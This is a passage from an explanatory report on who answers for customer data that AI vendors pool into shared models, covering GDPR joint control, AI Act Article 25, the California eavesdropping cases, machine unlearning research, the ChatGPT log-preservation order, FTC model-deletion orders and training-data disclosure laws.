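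*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click on it or have a Facebook account. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting the data and passing it on, because it had chosen to embed the button and benefited from the publicity. The shop wasn't responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

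For an ordinary summary request, the agency and the maker are not joint controllers, because the maker is only following instructions. Pooling is closer to *Fashion ID*, because an agency that leaves data contribution switched on in return for a better assistant resembles a shop that embeds a button. The agency would probably share responsibility for handing over the notes, while the maker alone would be responsible for the training. The argument is weaker if the agency's plan doesn't let it refuse, although the court might reply that the agency could have chosen another tracker.

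Joint control helps the candidate because she can exercise her rights against either company, including the one she knows. If both are responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can divide it between themselves. But if a shared model trained on the notes revealed her injury, the harm arose after the handover, so she might have to pursue the maker. She would then have to show that its model had learned from her file, which only the maker can easily find out.

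Joint controllers must also agree who does what. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that companies in a chain can do this when they may not know of each other. An agency could reach such an agreement with the company that makes its tracker, but hardly with one four steps away in the chain.

### Promises passed down the chain

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the maker must impose on the host the same data protection obligations it accepted from the agency. If the host breaks them, the maker is fully liable to the agency. In theory, each company can therefore hold the next one responsible, and every obligation carries over.

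The maker's promises to the agency can conflict with the host's terms. For example, the maker might promise that nobody keeps the agency's prompts, then adopt a model whose host must keep them for 30 days. If someone steals the prompts, the host can show that it followed its contract. The maker has broken its promise, but the agency will discover this only if somebody compares that promise with the host's contract.

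Contracts can also limit how much one company can recover from another. Suppose the agency pays €6,000 a year and its contract limits the maker's liability to one year's fees. If the leak affects 2,000 candidates and each wins €500, the agency owes €1 million and recovers €6,000 under the contract. The limit doesn't bind the candidates, who can claim directly from the maker if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the agency's instructions.

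Some clauses do protect people who never signed them. When personal data leaves the EU under the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, the people it describes can enforce many of the terms themselves. For the stolen prompts, the duties would run as follows:

| Company | Answers to | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The candidate and the data protection authority | What happened to the note after it left the agency |
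| Tracker's maker | The agency and the authority, and the candidate if it broke its own duties | What the host's staff did with the stored prompts |
| Cloud host | The maker and the authority, and the candidate if it broke its own duties | That the text was a confidential note about her |
| Model developer | The host, under their contract | That anyone ever sent the request |

The largest gap remains when nobody can establish what caused the harm. A company that has broken the GDPR can avoid paying compensation only if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible for the harm. But the candidate, who has none of the logs, first has to show that a breach of the rules led to her loss.

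### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties differently. Its "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work. The strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

Article 25 can transfer those duties to another company in the chain. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency uses a general writing assistant to rank candidates, it may therefore have to test the system, document it and secure it against attack, though it could do almost none of this.

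In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues warned that the draft Act would make the downstream company responsible for how somebody else had built the model, while the developer faced no obligations. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information, technical access and help. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its suppliers about such support.

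The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a provider put that ban in its terms, an agency that ignored it could have duties it can't meet. The Act also protects trade secrets, which could give suppliers grounds to withhold details.

Article 25 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It therefore doesn't help the candidate today. Even after it applies, it won't cover an assistant that only summarises notes, and it mainly sets out companies' obligations to each other.

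### Anthropic's models in Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs, shows how much a change of legal role can matter. Copilot originally relied on OpenAI's models, but in September 2025 Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's as well. An administrator had to switch them on. Requests then went to Anthropic under its own terms, outside Microsoft's usual data protection commitments, so a customer that used both kinds of model had to deal with two companies.

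In January 2026, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought the use of Anthropic's models in Copilot under Microsoft's own product terms and data protection addendum. Microsoft therefore had to answer to customers for what Anthropic did, and customers with complaints could go to the company they already had a contract with.

The change also meant that a company could gain a new subprocessor without doing anything, because Microsoft switched the models on by default for most commercial customers. They were off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. Microsoft also excluded the models from its EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process European customers' data within the region, so an administrator in Paris had to decide whether to send data outside that boundary.

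If a recruiter asks Copilot to draft an email about a candidate, the recruiter's agency is accountable to the candidate, Microsoft is accountable to the agency, and Anthropic is accountable to Microsoft. This is clearer than the September 2025 arrangement, but the agency still can't see into Anthropic's systems, so it depends on what Microsoft finds out and passes on.

The same developer can have a different role in another company's chain, as Anthropic does in Atlassian's. A candidate who learned only that "Claude" had processed her file would not know whether Anthropic had received it.

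### The eavesdropping cases in California

American courts have made some AI vendors directly accountable to people they have no contract with. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 forbids anyone to listen in on a telephone call without the consent of everyone on the line, but a participant in the call doesn't count as an eavesdropper. When a company uses an AI vendor's software to record its calls, courts have to decide whether the vendor is more like a tool of the company, such as a tape recorder, or a third party listening in.

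Federal judges in California have applied two tests for whether a vendor is a third party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a vendor that only recorded data for its client as an extension of that client. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge treated a vendor as a third party if it was capable of using the data for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), Judge Rita Lin applied the second test to AI. People who had phoned companies such as Hulu and Verizon alleged that Google's call-centre software had listened in, transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the staff. Google pointed to its terms, which barred it from training models on a business customer's data without that customer's permission. Lin allowed the case to proceed because the terms implied that Google could train on the calls if the customer agreed, which supported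 the claim that it was capable of doing so.

In August 2025, a second federal judge in the state took the same approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. A woman had phoned a Domino's to order pizza, and ConverseNow's AI assistant took the call. She alleged that ConverseNow used callers' conversations to improve its own products, and the court let her claim go ahead.

Neither court decided that the vendor had broken the law. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, but plaintiffs later need evidence. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a case about a shoe company's online chat and unrelated to ConverseNow, the federal appeals court ruled against the customer because it found no evidence that the vendor, Salesforce, had read messages in transit.

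The capability test gives companies a reason to consider pooling carefully, because a successful plaintiff can receive $5,000 for each violation without proving any loss. The test is also blunt, because it treats a vendor that trains on every call much like one that promises not to and keeps the promise. A vendor would be safer if it couldn't reuse the calls, for instance because it ran the software under confidential computing and kept no copy.

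Suppose the candidate lives in California and tells the recruiter about her back on a call that the tracker's assistant transcribes. If the maker's terms let it use transcripts to improve its products, she might have a claim against the maker even if nothing leaks. The agency could prevent this by telling her about the maker and getting her consent before the call. The law wouldn't cover notes the recruiter typed afterwards, because saving a file doesn't transmit a conversation.

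### Watching for misuse and keeping secrets

A provider that never looks at its customers' data can't tell whether they are misusing its service. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) proposed that providers watch for suspicious patterns of use. A customer that sends many different faces to a facial recognition service may be running mass surveillance, and one that keeps searching for the same face may be tracking a person. Billing systems already count requests, so a provider could detect some patterns without opening the content.

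Closer monitoring brings legal problems. Javadi and colleagues note that a provider that decides to monitor for its own reasons is likely to be a controller for that monitoring. If the data might include health information, the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, but it can't identify them without first processing the data. The researchers thought this could be resolved if a law required the monitoring and protected people's rights.

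They also worried that providers would prefer to "play dumb". Under EU law, a company that passively hosts other people's material isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, so checking for such content might make it liable. The EU's Digital Services Act has since reduced this risk by ensuring that a host doesn't lose its protection merely for investigating in good faith. It is still unclear whether running a model counts as hosting.

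In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose legal duties for companies that rent out computing power for AI. These companies would have to secure the systems, record who uses them, verify certain facts about customers and cut off those that break the rules. Airlines and banks already do similar work for governments when they check passengers' identities or look for money laundering.

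The proposal's basic checks do not require access to a customer's code or data. A host can probably tell from billing records and basic hardware readings whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. More detailed checks, such as what data went into the training, would require access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

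Their plan covers customers that train or run the most advanced models on a very large scale, and leaves out services that sell access to a finished model. It wouldn't detect someone trying to extract a candidate's note from a chatbot. It also built on an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Providers have meanwhile settled the conflict through contract exceptions that let them keep or review flagged content. If misuse is rare, these exceptions may mostly affect innocent customers. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 950 harmful requests and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests would be harmless. These could easily include one containing the CV of a microbiologist who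 has worked with dangerous bacteria.

A host can limit the harm by running a second automated check before a person reads anything, recording who opens an item, and deleting false alarms immediately. Telling the customer would also be reasonable, except where a warning would help an attacker.

Deleting everything also weakens accountability. If the host keeps no prompts, nobody can steal them, but investigators can't check what the model received. A log of events avoids much of this problem. It could show that a certain account opened file 4071 at 10:42 and sent it to a certain model, while containing none of the file's text.

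### Proposals for assigning responsibility

Cobbe and colleagues want the law to assign responsibility according to who actually has control, and to pay particular attention to the few large providers that many supply chains depend on. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, similarly suggest dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed to a risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. Under their proposal, the business that uses the AI would still carry the main responsibility.

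Holding each company liable for what it controls seems the fairest approach between the companies. If the host left its stored prompts unprotected, it should bear the cost. But somebody has to establish the facts first, and a candidate with a claim worth €500 can't pay for an investigation of four companies. The rule therefore works best for dividing the cost among the companies after she has received her money.

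The alternative is to make one party answer for the whole chain, whoever was at fault. According to a Jotwell review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, the problem of many hands has led to arguments for strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, and for enterprise liability, which falls on the business as a whole. A single answerable party can insure itself and has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. The EU is moving in this direction for some harms. Its Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of private data, but not the mere disclosure of a secret.

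Much depends on which company is held responsible. Candidates can find the agency most easily, but it can't inspect the chain of providers, and a large claim could bankrupt it. The tracker's maker holds the files, selects the host and can negotiate with it. An American case suggests that such a company may have to answer to candidates directly. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a court let a rejected applicant pursue a claim that the maker of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. That claim concerns discrimination rather than a leak, and it has not been proven.

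Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that identifies in advance the person or company answerable for each AI system, with machine-readable rules that software checks before the system acts. The registry could tell the candidate whom to approach. But governments and companies would have to build and adopt much new infrastructure, and the researchers list testing the proposal in practice among the open questions.

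Shared records are a more modest proposal. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on reviewability, the idea that organisations should record suitable information at every stage, starting with the decision to use an algorithm. In a chain of companies, each would log what it received, what it did and where it sent the result, using a common reference number. An investigator could then follow one request from the recruiter to the host and back.

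Records would help most with the candidate's immediate problem, that nobody can say what happened. But a complete log of who opened whose file is sensitive even without the text, and it is of little use to her if no one has the right to demand it. Combining two of the proposals would cover more of the gap. The maker would compensate her first, unless the agency itself had caused the leak, and then use the logs to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault. This would give the maker a financial reason to insist that its suppliers keep those logs.

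## Withdrawal: removing data from a trained model

Compensation wouldn't remove the candidate's injury from a shared model that had learned it. Suppose the agency, alarmed by the leak, tells the tracker's maker to stop using its notes. The maker could do three quite different things:

- Switch off data contribution. New notes no longer enter the pool, but the old ones stay in it.
- Delete the agency's notes from the training data. No future model will learn from them, but the existing model's parameters stay as they are.
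- Remove the notes' influence from the existing model, by altering or replacing it.

Many promises cover only stopping new sharing and deleting data already collected. Salesforce's opt-out, as Semjonova describes it, does both, with deletion within 30 days, but there is no mention of models already trained. Atlassian goes further by promising to retrain its models and to stop looking for recurring phrases in data the customer has already contributed.

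### Retraining in shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removing the influence of withdrawn data. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. After unlearning, each possible model must be exactly as likely as if the provider had never used the withdrawn data. Differential privacy falls short because it limits a record's influence without removing it. Removing it would require setting the privacy parameter, ε, to 0, and then the model couldn't learn anything.

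Retraining from scratch without the data meets the standard, but it is expensive. The maker can't simply subtract the agency's notes, because every adjustment to the parameters depends on all the earlier ones, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate what one note contributed. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training, which limits in advance how far a note's influence can spread. The maker of the tracker would proceed as follows:

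1. Shard. It divides its customers at random into 20 equal groups, or shards. All the agency's notes go into shard 7.
2. Isolate. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the 20 models exchange nothing. The agency's notes can influence only model 7.
3. Slice. It adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. Aggregate. To answer a request, it runs all 20 models and combines their results, for instance by majority vote.

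Suppose an AI maker splits its customers' data among 20 models and trains each model on its share one slice at a time, saving a copy before each slice. If an agency whose notes are in one of model 7's slices withdraws, the maker deletes the notes, goes back to the copy of model 7 saved before that slice, and retrains from there on the remaining data. The other 19 models don't change because they weren't trained on the agency's notes.

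One withdrawal therefore means retraining at most 5% of the whole. With many slices, the average falls to about 3.3%, because the maker has to repeat only about two-thirds of the shard's training. That share is more than half because each later stage also trains on the earlier slices, so it takes longer.

When withdrawals are handled together, those that fall in the same shard require only one retraining of that shard. If ten withdrawals are spread at random across 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)^10, or about 60%. On average, about eight shards therefore need retraining, which takes 40% of the computation of a full training run. Handling the ten one by one would take ten retrainings of 5% each, or half of a full run. Slicing could reduce both figures.

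The advantage of sharding disappears as withdrawal requests accumulate. If a provider with 20 shards processed 60 withdrawals in one batch, only about one shard would avoid retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard. A provider with 350,000 customers and 20 shards would reach that point if one customer in 5,000 withdrew between two retrainings.

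In experiments, using 20 shards of 50 slices each made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining for a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers, while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster. The share of photos whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each shard held too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, which was under one percentage point in one such test with ten shards.

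That last result is encouraging for the tracker's maker, which would probably fine-tune a ready-made model. But the experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. An assistant that writes summaries would have to combine 20 models' probabilities for every token, which is slow and costly. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops the method for image classifiers.

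Like differential privacy that protects whole customers, sharding by customer suits the agency better than the candidate, whose details may be in several shards.

SISA's guarantee also requires that customers' requests not depend on the published model. Agencies that leave because they saw the model repeat a client's fee would break this condition. As a remedy, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proposes that the provider select each shard independently of the others.

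### Approximate unlearning and output filters

Approximate unlearning alters the finished model instead of retraining it. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the withdrawn text to make the model less likely to produce it. Developers usually also train the model on other data to preserve its abilities. Approximate unlearning takes far less computation than retraining but doesn't guarantee that the withdrawn text no longer influences the model.

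An output filter takes even less work. It blocks certain answers, such as any that contain "Jana Novak", without changing the model. The maker could install one on the day she complained. But a question about a tidal turbine engineer in Orkney might produce an answer that describes her without naming her, and anyone who obtained the parameters could run the model without the filter.

Recent tests suggest that approximate unlearning often hides data in a model, like a filter, instead of removing it as retraining would. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model on news articles and emails from the energy company Enron. They applied 19 unlearning methods and then asked for private details, such as email addresses. They asked again after briefly fine-tuning each model on 50 examples, to see whether the details would come back.

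| Model | Details revealed on direct questioning | Details revealed after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53% | 60.60% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 54.27% |
| Negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to disfavour the private answer | 0.49% | 56.83% |
| RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations | 0.00% | 18.32% |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 13.14% |

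Fine-tuning revealed some addresses even from the retrained model, which had no memory of the emails, probably because many addresses follow a standard pattern. Gradient ascent left the model 41 points above this baseline, although it looked almost as clean as the retrained model when questioned directly. RMU came close to retraining but made the model much less useful, cutting its score on questions about the news from 27 to 8.

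These figures come from runs in which the methods had only 20% of the private records. When gradient ascent had half of them, recovery fell to 31%, so more complete requests can help. In the 20% runs, the model also stopped revealing the other 80% of the records, which nobody had asked to remove. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap in how the records affect the parameters. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the model had learned to avoid a type of question.

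Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, searched inside the model for information that unlearning was supposed to remove. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next, and a final step turns the last list into token probabilities. Unlearning can make that final step ignore a fact that the earlier layers still carry. The researchers trained a small decoder to read the numbers at each layer. When they asked one "unlearned" model what year a certain party took place, it answered 2004, but the decoder produced the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end.

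Ordinary users of the tracker can't attach a decoder or fine-tune the model, so for them suppression may be enough. But a thief, an insider or a company that receives the parameters could use either method to recover the suppressed details. The maker may also fine-tune the model again for unrelated reasons, which could bring those details back. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude from their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing a model can't establish that data has been removed from the documents a system retrieves, its stored memory or later updates.

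### Checking that the data has gone

The agency could run a crude check by adding notes on an invented candidate before it withdraws and asking the assistant about her afterwards. If the assistant gives the salary from the notes, the removal has failed. If it doesn't, the agency has learned little, because the model may never have memorised the salary or may still contain it without outputting it.

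Researchers more often use membership inference, scored by how well it separates withdrawn records from records the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means the test can't tell the two groups apart, which many studies treat as evidence of forgetting. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tried the test on models they had retrained without the withdrawn records, so they knew the correct result. With one collection of books, the score was 0.257 for one model and 0.122 for another, so the test would have indicated failure after a perfect deletion. For the first model, most of the error seems to have come from the comparison books, which differed from the withdrawn ones in other ways. When Gulati and Wunder chose comparison texts from the same source, the score was 0.523.

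The test can also mislead in the provider's favour. Some settings of gradient ascent brought the score close to 0.5 by damaging the model so badly that it became at least 12 times worse at predicting text it was supposed to keep. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each model to pass three checks, covering membership, general quality and whether the change was confined to the withdrawn records. They tried versions of three approximate methods, and none passed all three checks. They tested only small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and don't claim that the methods always fail.

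Their audit needs the withdrawn records, versions of the model from before and after the change, and some retrained models as a control. A regulator could demand all of this, but neither the agency nor the candidate could.

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) examine what a provider could show someone who asked for their data to be removed. They tested eleven removal methods on four criteria: whether the model forgets the data, whether it keeps its other abilities, whether it resists outsiders trying to find out what was removed, and whether there is evidence of the deletion. None met all four. Evidence and secrecy conflict, because an attacker can also use a visible trace of the deletion to infer that the person's data was in the model.

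One proposed solution trains the missing evidence into the model. The provider then drafts each answer with the original model and rejects drafts that appear to contain withdrawn content. The results improve, but the original model, which learned from the data, stays in service behind this filter. The candidate would get evidence that the maker had treated her note differently, even though what she wanted removed was still in use.

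Records of how the provider built the new model are more convincing than tests of its behaviour. Under SISA, an auditor could check which shard held the agency's notes, which saved copy the provider returned to, and which files it used afterwards. The auditor would still have to trust those records, or require the provider to produce them in a way it can't easily falsify, for example with remote attestation that covers the training files as well as the program.

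### Data and models at other companies

If a service provider has already sent customer data to an outside model developer, deleting the data from its own systems doesn't change the developer's copy or model. Vercel, for example, warns users that it can't reverse past sharing. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases personal data to notify each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and to name the recipients if the person asks. Notifying a developer doesn't remove the data from a model already trained on it. If the developer has published the model's parameters for download, it can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

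A company may also acquire a model without knowing how its developer obtained the data. Suppose the tracker's maker trains a screening model on candidates' notes unlawfully and licenses it to a job board. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) distinguishes three situations, assuming the breach was the lack of a legal ground for training:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The maker uses the model itself, and the model still contains personal data | Authorities decide case by case. If they order the maker to delete the data, it can't go on processing it. |
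| The job board uses a model that still contains personal data | The board must be able to show that its own use is lawful, and should have checked how the maker developed the model. |
| The maker has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use. |

The board should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to the candidates, the more thorough this check must be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat that declaration as conclusive. If the board relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training also counts against the board in the balancing test.

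A maker could break the law when training a model, anonymise the result and carry on using it. The EDPB limits this apparent loophole by letting authorities act against the original training and by requiring more than an assertion that the model is anonymous. The studies of unlearning make such an assertion harder to defend, at least when the maker's evidence is that the model no longer answers questions about the candidate.

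The EDPB also suggests that companies could go beyond their existing duties by inviting people to report when a model has repeated their data. People would include the prompts that produced the output, so that engineers can reproduce the problem and choose a suitable unlearning technique.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can forbid a company to delete data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Her order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

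According to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the order covered ChatGPT conversations, including temporary chats, and also the outputs OpenAI sent to paying API customers, which it had previously kept for 30 days. So a summary of a candidate's file could have stayed in OpenAI's logs because of a dispute over newspaper articles. OpenAI said that API customers with zero data retention weren't affected.

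OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the preservation order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users control whether it kept their conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected its arguments and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to preserve data for legal reasons, Dataconomy reports. The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve data, with some exceptions, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

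OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it still held some data from April to September. It said that only a small legal and security team could access this data, and that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. Keeping the logs therefore didn't give OpenAI permission to train on them.

European law also exempts data needed for legal claims from the right to erasure, so a promise to delete within 30 days is never absolute. If a company never stores the data, there is little a court can order it to preserve.

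### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes required the opposite, the deletion of a model along with its data. Mintz (2024) traces this remedy, known as algorithmic disgorgement, to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. Three later cases concerned more ordinary businesses:

- Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In 2021, the FTC gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the wrongly obtained data.
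- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without their parents' permission. In 2022, they agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and wrongly accused customers. In 2023, it accepted a five-year ban on such use. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms built on them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

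The Rite Aid order directly addresses data passed along a chain of providers. But all three cases ended in settlements, so they don't show that a court would impose the remedy on a company that fought it. They also concerned data that the companies had allegedly obtained or used wrongly, so an agency that validly agreed to training and later changed its mind couldn't rely on them.

The FTC now appears less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). He didn't rule them out, and Law360 quotes him as saying that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

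The FTC had already withdrawn its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. That case concerned fake reviews, not training data, so it is evidence of the commission's general attitude more than of its view on model deletion. In June 2026, the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The commission evidently still treats deleting stored data as a normal remedy, even if it no longer treats model deletion that way.

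### Whether deletion is disproportionate

Deleting a model can harm people who did nothing wrong. If the tracker's maker trained on ten million notes and had no right to use 10,000 of them, destroying the model would take a useful assistant away from every agency because of 0.1% of the data. Read literally, "in whole or in part" would require this even for a single note. Dataconomy reports that The New York Times is seeking the destruction of all models trained on its articles. Destroying them could affect a very large number of users.

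The case for deletion is that a fine lets the company keep what it gained. Suppose the 10,000 notes helped the maker win €20 million in sales, and it pays a fine of €2 million. It is still far ahead, and its competitors will notice. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reasons that algorithms are the product of the data they learn from, so a full deletion has to include them. A fine equal to the gain would also remove the incentive, but it is hard to calculate how much of a model's value came from particular notes. Even a very large fine would leave information about the candidate's injury in the model.

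The EDPB's opinion takes a middle position between the two. Authorities can order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. They should consider the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. They may also take into account that the company could repair the damage by retraining the model.

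The maker with 10,000 unlawful notes should probably have to retrain without them by a fixed date and filter its outputs in the meantime. Deleting the model is easier to justify when most of its training data was unlawful, because little would be left to retrain on. That would be the case if the maker had trained on all its customers' notes without a legal ground.

This approach is weak because the feasibility of removing data depends on choices the company made earlier. A company that trained its model in shards can remove one agency's notes for a twentieth of the cost, while one that trained a single model on everything can argue that removal is ruinously expensive. If authorities accept that argument without asking why the company didn't prepare for withdrawals, they reward the company that made withdrawals hardest.

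## Rules on disclosure, competition and public purchasing

Consent, objection and withdrawal help only if the candidate or her agency finds out about the pooling and acts on it. Other rules apply even if neither does. Some require developers to publish what they train on. Others restrict the largest platforms, make it easier to leave a provider, or set the terms on which governments buy AI.

### Publishing what went into a model

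| Law | Who must publish | Since when | What it asks about customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to the public | 1 January 2026 | Where the datasets came from, and whether they include personal information |
| Connecticut's privacy law | Companies that decide how to use personal data, above a size threshold or if they handle sensitive data | 1 July 2026 | Whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models |
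| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | Whether the developer trained on prompts, or on data from users of its other services |

California requires the most detail. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports 12 required disclosures, including the number of data points and the period of collection. The law covers free and paid services released since the start of 2022, according to the State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024). Conventus Law explains that it applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. The tracker's maker would therefore probably have to publish a summary if it fine-tuned an open model on its customers' notes.

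That summary might read, "Text from customers of our services, 10 to 100 million items, includes personal information, collected since 2016." The agency would learn that its notes may be in the model, which is more than many contracts reveal, but the candidate still wouldn't know whether the notes about her were included.

Enforcement of the Californian law is weak. Conventus Law notes that the law asks for "high-level" detail without defining the term, and has no compliance mechanism. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* also finds no fines or penalties in it. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

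Connecticut requires a simpler disclosure, in a place where customers are more likely to see it. Under an amendment signed in June 2025, companies must include a clear and conspicuous AI disclosure in their privacy notices, according to BCLP's *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law*. The amendment also lowered the law's general threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000. American Legal Blogger's *Connecticut, the Provisions State, Adds New Provisions to Its Privacy Law* (2025) reports that the law covers a company of any size if it handles any sensitive data. A small agency with a note about a back injury could therefore be covered if it did business in the state. The law exempts information about job applicants that a company uses only in that context, but training a shared model arguably goes beyond it.

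The amendment's rule on sales may matter more to the candidate than the notice does. Companies need consent to sell sensitive data, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*. Connecticut counts an exchange for any "valuable consideration" as a sale, even if it involves no money. An agency that contributed its notes in return for a better assistant might be selling them, and would then need the candidate's consent. No court appears to have tested this argument.

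The notice has a gap because it covers only large language models. A maker could use every customer's files to train a model that scores candidates or ranks search results and still truthfully answer "no".

The European Commission's template for the AI Act summary requires a developer to say whether it trained on data from users of its other products, and to describe those products in general terms. For cloud customers, this is the most useful question in the template. It fits a company such as Google, which develops models and also stores customers' documents. It probably would not cover the tracker's maker, because under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original.

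Fine-tuning rarely comes close to the threshold, which is a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Ten million notes of 500 tokens each contain 5 billion tokens. One pass through them takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The maker could train on every note in the tracker without having to provide a summary, and the original developer's summary would correctly omit the notes.

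Developers' descriptions of their training data suggest that a general summary may reveal little. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which describes the model's training and testing, lists information that users provide or generate among the sources of training data. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists data from users who opted in. A customer can learn from these cards that some users' data went into training, but not which products it came from or how much was used. Both companies wrote the cards voluntarily, before the Californian law took effect. A yes-or-no answer about each product and plan would be more useful to the agency than a longer list of datasets, and easier for a regulator to prove false.

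### Limits on the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses can't avoid if they want to reach customers. Two of its rules concern pooling:

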